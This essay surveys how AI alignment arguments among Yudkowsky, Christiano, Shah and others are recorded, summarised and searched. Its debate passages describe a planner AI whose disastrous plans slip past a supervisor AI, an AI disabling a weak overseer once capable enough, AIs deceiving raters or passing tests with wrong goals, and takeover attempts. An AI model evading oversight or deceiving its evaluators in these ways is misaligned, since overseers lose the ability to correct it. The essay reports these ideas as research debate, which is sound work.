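Point 10 follows from point 3. As Yudkowsky had told Shah, developers can't collect ratings for lethal behaviour, so they must train a system while it is harmless and hope that its good behaviour lasts. According to point 11, they also can't limit the system to tasks similar to those it has practised, because nobody can give an AI a million attempts at the sort of pivotal act Yudkowsky thinks necessary.

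In the 2021 conversations, Shah asked why an AI's planning should carry over to new situations when its acceptance of correction would not. Yudkowsky answers most fully in point 21 of his 2022 list. He argues that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but a system with the wrong goal may do well on every test developers give it, which leaves training nothing to correct. He concludes that abilities will carry over further than alignment does.

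The graduate student called Yudkowsky's reasoning on this subject sloppy and noted that Christiano hadn't gone into it much. He thought researchers might gain some confidence that a promising method would keep working by studying which solutions training tends to favour and running experiments on how behaviour changes as models grow. Another commenter argued that any theory of alignment should account for human beings, the only general intelligences anyone has seen.

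Noosphere89 argues, contrary to Yudkowsky, that alignment will carry over further than abilities. One reason given is that judging a result is usually easier than producing it, as with checking a proof. Noosphere89 also expects an AI to learn about human values early, because books are full of discussions of them, and points to children, who know what they want long before they can get it. The last argument is that an AI can assume something isn't good when it is unsure, but has to explore when it doesn't know how to do something.

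Most of this supports the claim that an AI will *understand* what people value. Yudkowsky can accept that and still expect the AI to want something else, like the servant in the coffee discussion, which understood its owner's requests perfectly but had the wrong objective. The argument about judging also assumes that the judge can see what happened, but point 18 is about outputs that fool the people who rate them.

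The post began as a comment under the list. MondSemmel recommended ways to format it, and an edited version came out in September 2024 with each of Yudkowsky's claims quoted above the reply. It also preserves comments from other threads, including one in which jdp disputes the idea that neural networks are fragile. Some critics had pointed to the strange output that language models gave to certain odd words, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". According to jdp, these words were left over from an older dataset and the models had never trained on them, so the failures were ordinary software errors and revealed little about neural networks. A reader who wondered about the comparison of AIs with nuclear cores in *AGI Ruin* would have been unlikely to find that comment on their own.

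### Why the student had kept his list private

Yudkowsky responded to the student's comparison by asking, "Why privately?!" He asked whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did, and said that anyone who thought they had a solution should speak up.

The student gave his reasons in order of importance. Turning his notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of work. He was not well known and feared that people would think he was a conceited newcomer. He had expected somebody more established to write a better reply, which Christiano did. He was also anxious about posting, and angry enough with the list that he might have sounded worse than he intended. Finally, he was going to teach a course on decision theory at Harvard and had thought of inviting Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture.

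Other commenters blamed Yudkowsky more directly. One told him that people stop proposing things when a respected leader calls their attempts useless and distracting, whatever he intends. Yudkowsky suspected that people feared others on the site as well as him, and someone replied that this was true but that those others had learned from his example. A more practical commenter advised people to treat Yudkowsky as a source of claims, ignore what he might think of them, and check whether each claim was true. That is sensible advice for someone already willing to post, but it doesn't show how many other private lists there were.

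### A reference to a million words

A later critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky led to another argument about what Yudkowsky had left unexplained. He suggested that people stop trying to produce alignment theory themselves and work on making humans more intelligent, so that those humans could solve the problem. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who had been with MIRI for about eight years, asked how the smarter humans would solve it, and whether they would use anything besides clever theory and safe trials on weaker systems.

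Yudkowsky answered that they could solve it however they liked, once they stopped expecting things to work that sometimes don't. He said he had guesses, "but any group that still needs my hints should wait and augment harder". A commenter called Peter thought this was harmful. He wrote that many twentieth-century physicists could never have worked out the basics of quantum mechanics themselves, but they did useful research after somebody else had explained those basics to them.

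A commenter named Ben replied that Yudkowsky had already written more than one million words, on LessWrong, on the site Arbital and in MIRI's papers, and that anyone who wanted to know how he would approach the problem could read them. That would take about 67 hours at 250 words a minute. Another commenter, Said, asked whether anyone had read it all and now understood. He pointed out that Kosoy seemed to have misunderstood some major part of it, despite her years at MIRI.

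Over several comments, Ben suggested Soares as a likely example, but he wasn't sure how much of Soares's understanding came from the reading rather than from working with Yudkowsky or thinking of the same things himself. He said Wei Dai and some MIRI researchers had understood enough to make progress on particular questions. He had meant only that reading Yudkowsky's careful work was a better way to learn his approach than asking him for quick guesses. That is probably true, but it is a much weaker claim, and it doesn't help Kosoy find an answer to her question.

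The same thing had happened under the 2021 chat, where a commenter imagined how exasperated Yudkowsky must be that defenders of prosaic alignment had not read his long series of posts about clear thinking. The commenter then explained that the series teaches ways of thinking from which readers might work out the case against prosaic alignment, but doesn't make that case itself.

In another reply in the later thread, a commenter objected that OpenAI was already planning to leave much of alignment research to future AIs, and that Yudkowsky had proposed the same thing with humans in place of the AIs. The commenter thought his version was worse, because society allows developers to control AIs in ways it would never allow with people.

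### An objection the supplement did not answer

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book for general readers, came out in 2025 with an online supplement. One defender on LessWrong said the book was not meant to settle specialists' disputes about exact probabilities, and guessed that more than a hundred people with many different views had commented on it before publication.

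But the supplement has room for more detail, so a LessWrong commenter searched its chapter 4 material for a reply to Christiano. The chapter relies on the comparison with evolution that Yudkowsky had also used against Shah. In his reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano had said that animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thought that people bred for friendliness and corrigibility would quite likely show both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the friendliest and cleverest of them kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought it might not fail until people were far more capable than they are now.

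The commenter found no answer in the supplement and asked whether there was one. Yudkowsky evidently knew about Christiano's post, since he had praised it when it came out. The commenter was not hostile to the book's conclusion, and had given copies of it to two mathematics professors and donated $1,000 to MIRI.

Duncan, a MIRI staff member who is not a technical researcher, replied after a message in MIRI's internal chat alerted him to the question. He said that Yudkowsky and Soares had not seen his answer and that he imagined them being lukewarm about it. He argued that training shapes an AI only in the respects that developers test. Similarly, natural selection made tigers hard for deer to see but did nothing to stop them from being bright orange, because deer can't easily tell orange from green. Dog breeders at least start with an animal whose nature they know, yet people who wanted bulldogs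 and pugs also got dogs that can't breathe properly.

Duncan added that very different systems can pass the same tests equally well. The commenter objected that training doesn't choose among them at random, because it favours simple solutions. A number sequence shows what they were arguing about. Suppose the training examples are 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2*n* fits them, and so does

2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)

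For the fifth number, the first rule gives 10 and the second gives 34. A learner that is biased towards simple rules will predict 10, so there is little reason to worry just because the second rule exists. But if the developer wanted the numbers to rise to 8 and stay there, the learner is wrong even though it found the simplest rule. The commenter thought Duncan was warning people about 34 when he should have been explaining why 10 might be wrong.

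Duncan agreed that the preference for simplicity was real and was some reason for hope, but didn't think it was strong enough to remove the problem. He still believed what he had written, though slightly less confidently, and said he would try to separate the two problems more clearly in future. The commenter also conceded something, because another researcher, Steven Byrnes, had just shown him a better version of the argument about counting possible goals. Both improved their positions, but a reader looking up Christiano's objection in the book's supplement won't learn that from chapter 4.

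Someone else writing for MIRI explained such gaps by saying that time is limited, and that for now they wanted to spend it scaring policymakers and the public, who they thought ought to be scared. That is a reasonable priority for an organisation that wants governments to act, but it means the specialists' best objections may get an answer only when somebody at MIRI happens to see them.

### What MacAskill meant

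The philosopher William MacAskill, a prominent figure in effective altruism, reviewed the book in a Twitter post with more than 100,000 views. Yudkowsky had argued that even if AI improves gradually, people get only one chance to prevent a takeover, the "first critical try." MacAskill thought this was misguided because people could align an AI slightly below human level, then use it to help align the next one, and so on up to superintelligence.

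Bensinger's reply to the review attributed to MacAskill the view that alignment was going well and that the world should race towards superintelligence. He had reasons to read it this way, since MacAskill wanted to use AI labour for alignment research, which seemed to require building the AIs first, and had rejected the book's demand that governments make it illegal for companies to charge ahead. Oliver Habryka answered on LessWrong that Bensinger was putting too much weight on one badly phrased paragraph. He thought MacAskill was probably rejecting a crude, immediate worldwide ban, and would support some regulation and even a pause under certain conditions.

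Buck Shlegeris, who was helping to run the alignment group Redwood Research in 2021, privately told Bensinger that his account was a "ridiculous straw man". The review calls the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI "enormously important". Shlegeris believed MacAskill put the chance at perhaps 5 per cent and that MacAskill considered AI companies reckless. In Shlegeris's experience, people at MIRI often took "this will probably be fine because of *Y*" to mean "we have a plan, *Y*, that guarantees it will be fine".

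Bensinger said he had taken "enormously important" as a polite phrase that might describe a risk of one in 10,000. He thought he had lacked context that Shlegeris had from talking to MacAskill. But Shlegeris had asked AI models to compare the summary with the review, and their answers also described the summary as inaccurate and unfair. Claude's answer largely matched Shlegeris's own impression, though it had no access to those private conversations. This is some evidence that the review was clear enough for an outsider to understand, though the answer may have depended on Shlegeris's prompts, which he doesn't quote. Comparing the two texts also couldn't establish what MacAskill believed.

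Bensinger admitted that he had been too confident, and said he should have set out the tensions in the review and asked MacAskill where he stood on each. He still thought the review would mislead most readers, because few would guess how much MacAskill might agree with MIRI about slowing AI down. Shlegeris disagreed, and said MIRI had chosen to build the book around the much stronger claim that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

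They had this conversation after the public argument, and Bensinger later copied it into the comments. He had also promised to link one critic's objection from the top of his original post. When Bensinger wrote, he had not yet seen MacAskill confirm either reading.

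## Discussions published with a summary attached

Bensinger had to guess at MacAskill's views because he was working from a short text and hadn't asked MacAskill about them. In late 2022 Conjecture, an alignment company, arranged for people who disagreed about AI to question each other directly. The 2021 MIRI conversations had inspired the project, but those logs were published in full without a summary at the top. Conjecture lightly edited each transcript and put a summary above it.

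Miotti (2023) wrote in *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* that organisations can't coordinate on AI until they at least know one another's positions. For these discussions, the organisers first settled on topics with each guest. The two speakers then typed for about two hours in a private Slack channel, with a moderator if one was available. By default they discussed how hard alignment is, since Conjecture disagreed with most people about that. Guests could clarify their remarks, remove sensitive passages or veto publication.

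### Christiano and Alfour

On 11 December 2022 Paul Christiano talked with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture. Christiano expected AI labs to put 5 to 50 per cent of their investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risk looked. Alfour expected 1 to 5 per cent, but he was more worried that the money wouldn't buy useful research, because funders can't easily tell good alignment work from bad.

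They also disagreed about how much researchers can learn before AI becomes dangerous. Alfour feared that systems would begin to represent information in new ways, leaving researchers unable to read their internals. For example, if developers trained a system not to produce the internal pattern that stands for a forbidden idea, the system might learn to represent the idea differently. Christiano asked why nobody could try this on a harmless model first. A footnote to the summary lists this among the questions they had no time to settle.

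They spent longest on whether AI could help people supervise AI. In Christiano's simplified plan, a planning AI proposes actions and a supervisor AI answers people's questions about what those actions would do. People use the answers to decide how much to reward the planner. Alfour imagined a supervisor that can judge the effects of plans only one day ahead. The planner learns to avoid plans that go wrong within a day, then gains the ability to plan years ahead and proposes a plan that would be disastrous in the long run. The supervisor detects nothing wrong, and people approve the plan.

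Christiano thought the "magic" was in the step where the planner gains its new ability, because Alfour hadn't said how that happens. Whatever lets the planner predict further ahead might help the supervisor too. In Christiano's version the two are parts of the same network and learn from the same data. If the planner is going to use a calculator, the supervisor can help people judge beforehand whether that is a good idea, and both receive the result.

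Christiano wanted the supervisor's answers to be at least as accurate as what the planner implicitly believes, though they don't have to be right about everything. Asked what a machine will do to the temperature of a room, the supervisor might give a 30 per cent chance that the temperature will fall and a 70 per cent chance that it will stay the same. Christiano argued that training can always produce a supervisor that reports the planner's beliefs, and will produce a different one only if it scores better. But people do the scoring, so a convincing falsehood might sometimes score better than the truth. Christiano said his own research was about cases where the planner knows something that the supervisor doesn't use in its answers.

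Eventually they reached what both thought might be the main crux. Alfour worried that even a well-aligned network would become a small part of a larger system, made up of its notes, its tools and other AIs, and that the larger system would pursue something else. He compared this to the way language, writing and computers had taken people further from what natural selection rewarded. Christiano agreed that a network with only pencil and paper could, in principle, carry out a plan to disempower everyone without representing that plan internally. He also agreed that human feedback and interpretability tools wouldn't help much with this problem.

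He still saw little reason for pessimism. If people before the invention of writing had worried that it would change human values, he said, they should have tried to leave their descendants in a good position and not worried much about the problem itself, since their descendants would have a long time to deal with it. AI might make such changes much faster, but it would also speed up the work of understanding them. Alfour therefore had to explain why AI systems would change in ways they were trying to avoid without getting equally good at preventing those changes. Alfour accepted this and said he had been about to address it. Soon afterwards they noticed they had only half an hour left, and they ended up discussing how AI labs would behave.

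In his comparison, Christiano assumes that people have already aligned the AI systems that will deal with the problem. Alfour accepted this for the sake of argument, but it is a large assumption.

### Checking the summary

The summary is about 2,000 words long, and the transcript is several times that length. In the chat, Christiano and Alfour used several names for the two AIs, including "RL-AI" and "SupAI". The summary mostly calls them the Planning AI and the Supervisor AI, though "RL-AI" appears in places. Christiano and Alfour were writing in several Slack threads at once, so part of their discussion of interpretability appears in the middle of the transcript's section on supervision. The summary puts that part with the rest of the discussion of interpretability.

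The summary is less helpful on the main crux. It includes Alfour's argument and Christiano's admission that the usual techniques wouldn't help, but leaves out all of Christiano's reasons why later AI systems could handle the problem, including the comparison with writing. Anyone who reads only the summary will think he conceded much more than he did.

The summary's section on warning signs contains a plain mistake. Alfour asked whether Christiano expected AI systems to try to take over and fail. According to the summary, Christiano "actually expects them" and thinks such failed attempts would persuade the major labs to slow down. In the transcript, he answers, "I don't think it’s that likely you get failed takeovers".

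Christiano expected some prominent failures that would look relevant. He also imagined a laboratory experiment in which researchers give an AI a weak overseer that corrects it whenever it cheats. The AI behaves well until it is clever enough to disable the overseer, and then does so on its first attempt. Christiano compared this to proving motive. Researchers would also have to show means, using separate tests that indicate a real system has some chance of carrying out a coup. He thought the two kinds of evidence together would convince even labs that weren't very sympathetic.

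He also had doubts about the experiment. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may behave well under any overseer and fail only once they exceed roughly human level. In that case, an experiment with a weak overseer would miss the problem.

So the mistake misleads readers about what to look for. If they think Christiano predicted clumsy coups, they may be reassured when none happen, although he designed his experiment for the case where an AI waits until it can succeed. Miotti's series page names Christiano as one of the post's authors, and Conjecture let guests clarify their positions, but the mistake was still published. Readers can find it in a few minutes by comparing the "Coordination" sections of the summary and the transcript, which are on the same page.

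### Shah and Leahy

Conjecture's other published discussion was between Rohin Shah and Connor Leahy, who works there. Leahy expected an AI's abilities to improve suddenly while its goals failed to keep up, an idea often called the "sharp left turn". Shah agreed with one step after another of Leahy's argument, then suggested that he define the sharp left turn precisely before arguing for it.

The moderator, Akash Wasil, asked both men how likely it was that advanced AI would get out of control and disempower humanity. Leahy said 90 per cent, and Shah said it was less likely than not. Wasil remarked that they had agreed on a lot and still reached very different numbers. They differed partly because they expected different amounts of warning. Shah thought at least a year would pass between systems that pursue goals as coherently as people do and a system that takes over the world. Leahy thought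 the gap could be much shorter, and found even a year alarming.

Shah and Leahy ended by discussing a language model that sometimes writes "lilac" when it should write "violet". Shah expected that further training on correct examples would fix this. Leahy wanted a method that would make the model use the words correctly even in cases nobody checked. Shah thought this was the wrong standard for current systems. He preferred to ask whether developers could correct a model that could do something well but did it badly. Leahy called this a crux he would like to discuss further, and then let Shah go. Christiano and Alfour had also run short of time soon after finding a crux. A two-hour limit makes participation easier and gives readers less to read, but it cut off both discussions when they were getting most interesting.

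### What Conjecture couldn't publish

In its retrospective, Conjecture reported that people from the Alignment Research Center, DeepMind and OpenAI had agreed to take part, along with the independent researcher John Wentworth, which makes four discussions. OpenAI strongly advised its researcher not to publish, so Conjecture left that discussion unpublished. Conjecture promised to publish Wentworth's shortly, but Miotti's series page lists only Christiano's and Shah's.

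The organisers had hoped that public statements would keep people consistent, that commenters would catch mistakes and that later debates could start from better arguments. They thought the discussions were valuable, but were disappointed by how many people wanted to take part but said their employers wouldn't allow it, even with a right of veto. The project also took a lot of time. Conjecture paused the project, concluded that the company lacked the status in the field to get enough people involved, and encouraged somebody with more status to try.

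The comments make the employers look somewhat less obstructive. Shah wrote that DeepMind hadn't discouraged him from discussing AI risk. His discussion was late because the transcript still needed cleaning up and he hadn't sent it to anyone at DeepMind for review. When another reader asked which organisations had refused, Miotti answered that people at MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund hadn't been interested at the time. Anthropic's people hadn't taken part because of its strict rules on public communication. Miotti admitted that he had overgeneralised in the retrospective.

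Shah's discussion with Leahy came out on 1 May 2023, according to an audio version of Jimenez (2023), *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*. The conversation lasted about two hours and took some five months to reach readers.

### LessWrong's dialogues

*[New LW Feature] "Debates"*, an undated LessWrong post that may be a joke, describes the "laborious process" of getting the 2021 Discord chats into the site's editor. By mid-October 2023, the site had a feature that let people write their conversations there directly.

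*Announcing Dialogues* explains how dialogues worked. One user chose a title and invited others, and they all wrote in the same document. Each could see what the others were typing and begin a reply before they had finished, but was supposed to let them post first so that the messages stayed in a sensible order. If one participant changed another's words, the change appeared as a suggestion that the other could reject. Oliver Habryka, one of the site's developers, recommended publishing after three or four substantial exchanges and adding more later if people liked it. Readers could subscribe to new replies.

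At first people looked for dialogue partners by posting comments that listed subjects they wanted to discuss. Habryka offered several about AI, including the basic case for expecting a catastrophe and whether experiments on large models had sped up alignment research. Somebody offered to discuss the first, and Habryka invited them to a dialogue.

The developers then built a matching page, described in *New LessWrong feature*. It showed each user the people whose writing they had upvoted most over the previous 18 months, and the user privately ticked anyone they would like to talk to. If two people ticked each other, the site asked both for topics and a preferred format, then opened a dialogue with suggestions for how to start. The developers compared this to corridor conversations at a conference, which are often more useful than the talks. They suspected that many important conversations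 failed to happen only because nobody had arranged them.

Some users thought the page made things harder. One said the anonymous notifications were more annoying than an ordinary message would have been. Another was willing to talk to almost anyone who had a topic in mind, but had none to propose, so they didn't want to tick any names. A third wrote that they would never contact their best matches, who knew so much more than they did, for fear of distracting them from alignment research. Users could also match with themselves, which a developer promised to fix.

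The developers promoted dialogues heavily. On 5 November they held *Online Dialogues Party* (2023), with prizes for categories such as "least wrong dialogue". The EA Forum added the feature later that month for a week of debates about donations. But only 20 per cent of people who answered LessWrong's 2023 survey said they knew how to make a dialogue, according to a prediction-market question about the 2024 survey, and presumably fewer had made one. It is unclear how many dialogues were about alignment, but two of the five examples in the announcement touched on it. One was about a researcher's time at MIRI, and the other was an interview with someone who had chosen alignment over biology.

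Conjecture asked its guests for two hours of their time and some checking, and edited and summarised the discussions itself. People who write a dialogue don't need an organiser, but they have to do all the work themselves. Habryka was willing to set aside 5 to 10 hours for a good one. The announcement contains no request for a summary at the end. A dialogue is tidier than a raw chat log, but a reader may still have to read all of it to find out whether anybody changed their mind.

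According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, LessWrong has since moved its editor to different software. It is uncertain whether people can still start a dialogue there in 2026.

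## Maps, wikis and search tools for finding arguments

A summary like Conjecture's helps someone who has already found the right conversation. A reader who wants to know how people have answered a particular objection may need passages from ten conversations and not know which ones to look in. Several people have built maps, indexes and search tools that cover many debates, but most of these tools leave out comments.

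### Argument maps

Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, drew a diagram of claims on which alignment researchers disagreed. Each claim appears as a question in a box, and arrows lead from the possible answers to other claims, to ways things could go wrong and to kinds of research. An arrow means that one answer supports another but doesn't prove it. The accompanying post discusses 15 of the claims and suggests further reading for each.

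One path starts with the question of whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent that pursues goals without limit. The second question is whether a catastrophic failure would be extremely hard to recognise or anticipate. Someone who answers yes to the first has more reason to answer yes to the second, because such an agent may deceive people until it can win and will look for a way round each safeguard. Answering yes to both leads to the conclusion that developers need something close to a proof that a system is aligned. Someone who answers no to the first question can more easily hope to notice failures and correct them along the way, as LeCun did.

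The first question on this path has five suggested readings, none of them a comment thread. The second has only one, a comment thread about whether avoiding such failures requires new mathematical foundations, so readers can go straight from the map to the argument. The conclusion has no reading list because the post provides lists only for the claims that lead to conclusions.

Only two of the other claims link to comment threads. One is about whether a collection of specialised systems would outperform a single general one, and the other is Christiano's idea that a somewhat corrigible system will tend to correct its own remaining faults. For sudden progress, the post cites the whole Hanson–Yudkowsky debate rather than a specific chapter.

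A reader of one map asked why an arrow ran from goal-directed AI to a box about AI outcompeting people economically. One of the mapmakers replied a few months after drawing it, but was no longer certain because they hadn't written down the reason in detail. The mapmaker worked out a plausible explanation, then declined to add another arrow because the connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". Mapmakers can draw an arrow without explaining it, whereas people in a comment thread usually have to give their reasons for a step because somebody will ask.

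Another commenter noticed that the map had no box for whether AI researchers will be careful by default. LeCun's 2019 case had depended heavily on the assumption that they will be. The mapmaker agreed that this was a crux.

In October 2021, a reader who had started rebuilding the diagram in other software asked whether anyone still used it and whether a newer version existed. No answer appears in the thread, but a larger project had already begun. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) extends Cottier and Shah's map after a wide review of the literature and discussions with experts. It also describes software that can attach probabilities to the claims.

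Some invented numbers show what the probabilities add. Suppose a reader gives a 50 per cent chance that the first AGI will be a goal-directed agent. The reader thinks that a hard-to-spot catastrophe has a 60 per cent chance if it is and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. The overall chance is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35%

If a good comment then persuades the reader that a goal-directed agent is only 20 per cent likely, the overall chance falls to 20 per cent. The calculation shows how far the conclusion would move if an argument failed, which is what Shah wanted to know when he asked Yudkowsky what role an argument played. But people still have to choose the 50, the 60 and the 10, and they argue in threads about their reasons for choosing them.

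Drawing and updating such a model by hand takes a lot of work. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents a system that extracts probabilistic models from ordinary text. The system could greatly reduce that work, but threads would be a hard test. In the invented thread about testing, for example, it would have to detect that Ana's concession in Chloe's branch had answered Ben.

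### Wiki pages, reviews and open threads

A wiki page is easier to keep current than a diagram, because any reader who finds a relevant post can add it. LessWrong's wiki pages combine user-editable text with a list of posts that users have tagged with the subject. The tags apply to whole posts, so an ordinary comment appears on the page only if an editor links to it in the text. Even the careful wiki index of the 2008 debate is a list of posts.

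LessWrong's annual review has the same limit, because users can nominate, review and vote on posts from an earlier year, but not comments. Christiano's comparison of alignment to a cryptography library is in a comment under Zhu's FAQ, so reviewers could praise the FAQ but couldn't vote for the comparison.

People can get round this by turning comments into a post. Turner could review the 2019 Facebook argument because Pace had copied it into a LessWrong post, and Noosphere89's reply to *AGI Ruin* was also made into a post. Editors can reprint comments too, as MIRI did with some of Yudkowsky's and Hanson's in the 2013 ebook. In each case, someone had to decide that the comments were worth republishing. The reviews are themselves comments, so readers have to find a good assessment of an old debate as well as the debate itself.

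Beginners can ask questions in LessWrong's regular open threads. *Open Thread Winter 2025/26* invites newcomers to introduce themselves and recommends a selection of posts on the site's core ideas, then its library and recent posts picked by the moderators. These are sensible places to start, but none of them shows who has answered whom about alignment. A newcomer who asks may get an excellent reply, but the next newcomer probably won't see it because there will be a new open thread by then.

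### A chatbot and the texts behind it

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, started AISafety.info, a set of questions and answers about the risk that AI will destroy humanity. When AISafety.info published *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, the site had 280 answers and hundreds of drafts, and small teams of paid editors had twice spent three months improving them. This is distillation in Olah and Carter's sense, and it works well for objections that many people raise, but less well for one that only a single person has made in a comment.

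The site added a chatbot in December 2023, and AISafety.info's *AI Safety Chatbot* explains how it worked. The developers collected papers and posts, cut each text into fixed-size chunks, and turned every chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asked a question, the program found the chunks whose numbers were closest to the question's and gave them to a language model, at first GPT-3.5, which wrote an answer with links to the sources. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot generates an answer only if there is no human-written one to show. The same page warns that the chatbot sometimes makes things up.

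The texts come from a collection that Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) began for *Researching Alignment Research*. They argued that alignment researchers share ideas across many media to save time, which makes the field hard for young researchers to enter. They collected the existing research and looked for subfields in it.

*AI Alignment Research Dataset*, the collection's public description, reports 14,271 entries, including selected posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum. An entry can record the number of comments on a post but has no field for their text. The description also warns that LessWrong posts dwell on doom, so a chatbot that relies on them may find arguments for catastrophe more easily than replies.

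The 2021 logs are probably in the collection, because MIRI posted them on the Alignment Forum, one of the sources. But cutting them into fixed chunks could separate a reply from the message it answers. When Ngo told Yudkowsky that an argument fails if it depends on an unstated assumption, Yudkowsky answered "Sure". A chunk that starts with that answer would leave out what he was agreeing with. The chatbot's link would lead to the whole log, and the reader would have to find the passage.

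Volunteers connected with AISafety.info maintain the collection, but they have fallen behind. A reader commenting on AISafety.info's launch post pointed out that nobody had updated the collection and that the chatbot seemed to lack information about some newer sites. In 2026 somebody who works on the code said in the comments on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* that the public copy was out of date, that making the program collect comments was still a major job to do, and that they were the main bottleneck. They hoped to return to the work but wouldn't promise to.

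The post above that exchange describes another index that misses most of these debates. Its author started with about 350 papers, gathered about 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude summarise and tag the ones that were clearly about AI safety. The database now has nearly 4,000 papers. The author acknowledges that this method under-represents blog posts. Comments are even less likely to be included, because papers seldom cite them. The author was planning to add forum posts, starting from the volunteers' code.

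### Searching the comments

The forums' own tools have improved slowly. *Forum feature update* announced better search and sortable results on the EA Forum. *JargonBot Beta Test* describes LessWrong's test of a machine-made glossary that explains difficult terms in a post. One of its developers worried that authors would approve too few of the explanations, and hoped that the site might one day adjust a text to the reader's level. The glossary may help readers who don't know what corrigibility is, but it won't help them find the thread where Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about it.

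Outsiders have done more to make comments searchable. *I built a semantic search engine for LessWrong* describes a tool that compares documents by meaning, so it can match texts that use different words. It covers posts from LessWrong and 173 Substack publications, as well as 289,721 LessWrong comments, about 20 times the number of items in the whole alignment collection. A user enters the address of a post and gets the 100 most similar documents. The tool leaves out anything with fewer than 5 karma, so it misses good replies that few people voted for. It also doesn't work for posts published after its last update, on 19 April.

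This tool should be better at finding a comment than a passage in a log. It splits each document into chunks of about 360 tokens, gives each chunk a vector (a list of numbers for its meaning) and averages the vectors into one. It then measures how closely two documents' vectors point in the same direction, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose a log has 100 chunks on 100 unrelated subjects, and one of them exactly matches a short post that a reader has entered. A comment consisting of that chunk alone would score 1, but the log would score

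1 / √100 = 0.1

Real logs are less mixed than this, so the loss is smaller. But a long conversation on many topics will still rank below a short comment on one, even if the conversation contains the best version of the argument.

A later tool, *Semantic search over every LessWrong post*, lets users search by typing or pasting any text. It covers only posts, adds new ones every few hours, and costs almost nothing to run. When its developer pasted in its announcement, the top result was the earlier tool's announcement. The earlier tool's developer commented that LessWrong's existing search was imprecise and that search by meaning should be a core feature of the site.

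Scry, which its developer announced in *Show LW*, is the most flexible of these tools. It combines search by meaning with ordinary database queries and covers LessWrong, research papers and an archive of tweets. A reader can connect it to an AI assistant and ask, for example, for all of Christiano's comments from the summer of 2018 that resemble a given sentence about cryptography. It can also repeat a search regularly and email the reader when the results change. That would suit the reader who looked for a reply to Christiano's point about animal breeding and found none in the book's supplement. But the assistant has to write a good query, and a reader who gets no results can't easily tell whether the query was bad or the argument is missing.

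| Tool | Comments | Logs published as posts | What a result points to | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map by Cottier and Shah | Links to three threads | None from 2021, which came later | A post, a longer work or a thread | Apparently nobody |
| Chatbot by AISafety.info | No | Probably | A post or paper | Specialists and volunteers |
| *I built a semantic search engine for LessWrong* | Yes, with 5 karma or more | Yes, up to the last update | A post or probably a single comment | One developer |
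| *Semantic search over every LessWrong post* | No | Yes | A post | One developer |
| Scry, in *Show LW* | Yes | Yes | Whatever the query asks for | One developer |

The two tools that cover comments each depend on one person's time and money. If that person stops, the comments will still be on LessWrong but will be as hard to find as before.

### Asking a machine to summarise a log

A reader who has found a log can also ask a language model to summarize it. Researchers have begun to classify the errors models make when summarizing conversations. For *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), full-time annotators compared machine-written summaries with the dialogues and marked the errors. The categories include swapped speakers, turns in the wrong order, remarks whose meaning has changed and statements nobody made. Missing material is a separate kind of error.

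People make these mistakes too. Conjecture's summary changed Christiano's meaning in one place and left out some of his reasons in another, so anyone comparing a model's summary with a human one should check both for them.

The annotators judged a summary only against the conversation, even if a speaker had got something wrong. That is the right test of a summary, but it doesn't catch speakers' factual errors in these debates. For example, Yudkowsky gave a figure from memory for AlphaGo's chances against Lee Sedol, and a commenter later challenged it. A model would need the comments to report that challenge, and if given only the log, it could repeat the figure and still get full marks.

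*OSynth* (2026) tests summaries of workplace meetings, including what carries over from one meeting to the next. A language model scores the summaries from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coverage, accuracy and conciseness. Attribution has its own score, so the model must ignore who said what when it scores accuracy. Separate scores help show which skill a model lacks, but a summary of the 2019 debate that attributed Russell's arguments to LeCun could still get a 5 for accuracy. Anyone choosing a model to summarise debates should therefore look at the attribution score first.

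A workplace meeting is also an easier case than the 2021 logs. One example in *OSynth* is a meeting between two people where the summary has to name the right person for a task. The 2021 logs have several speakers, who often restate views they don't hold, and notes and later comments are inserted between their messages. A low error rate on meetings would be weak evidence of accuracy on these logs, and it is uncertain how often current models get such logs wrong.

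After another LessWrong user asked Wei Dai whether he would be willing to outsource philosophy, Dai tested several models by asking them to predict his answer. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 got it right on the first try, and it got it wrong on the second. GPT-5 predicted that he would refuse because he didn't trust current AI systems enough. In fact, Dai had spent decades trying to work out how to outsource philosophy safely, and had said so in public writing. One question about one person is very little evidence, but it shows that a model can attribute a view to someone who rejects it and give a plausible reason for it. Shlegeris asked models to compare Bensinger's account of MacAskill with its source, which is probably easier for a model than predicting someone's opinion.

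## What newcomers pay, and why the debates stay in threads

Search tools and machine-made summaries help, but newcomers still have to find the exchange, read it, supply the background the speakers took for granted, and check whether a later reply changed the argument. The effort of reading is easy enough to estimate, while nearly everything known about the other three tasks comes from individual readers describing their own trouble.

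### How long the reading takes

In late December 2021, Fin Moorhouse, writing as finm (2021), guessed in *Two Podcast Opportunities* that the MIRI conversations released by then amounted to about 14 hours of content. He thought many people would love to read them but had no time to "trawl through that much text", so he proposed recording them. At 150 spoken words a minute, 14 hours is about 126,000 words, which would take nearly nine hours to read silently at 240 words a minute.

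The last three logs came out the following February. In Barnett's podcast they run for 2 hours 46 minutes, 1 hour 13 minutes and 1 hour 1 minute, or exactly five hours together:

14 + 5 = 19 hours of audio

19 × 60 × 150 = 171,000 words

171,000 / 240 ≈ 713 minutes, or just under 12 hours of reading

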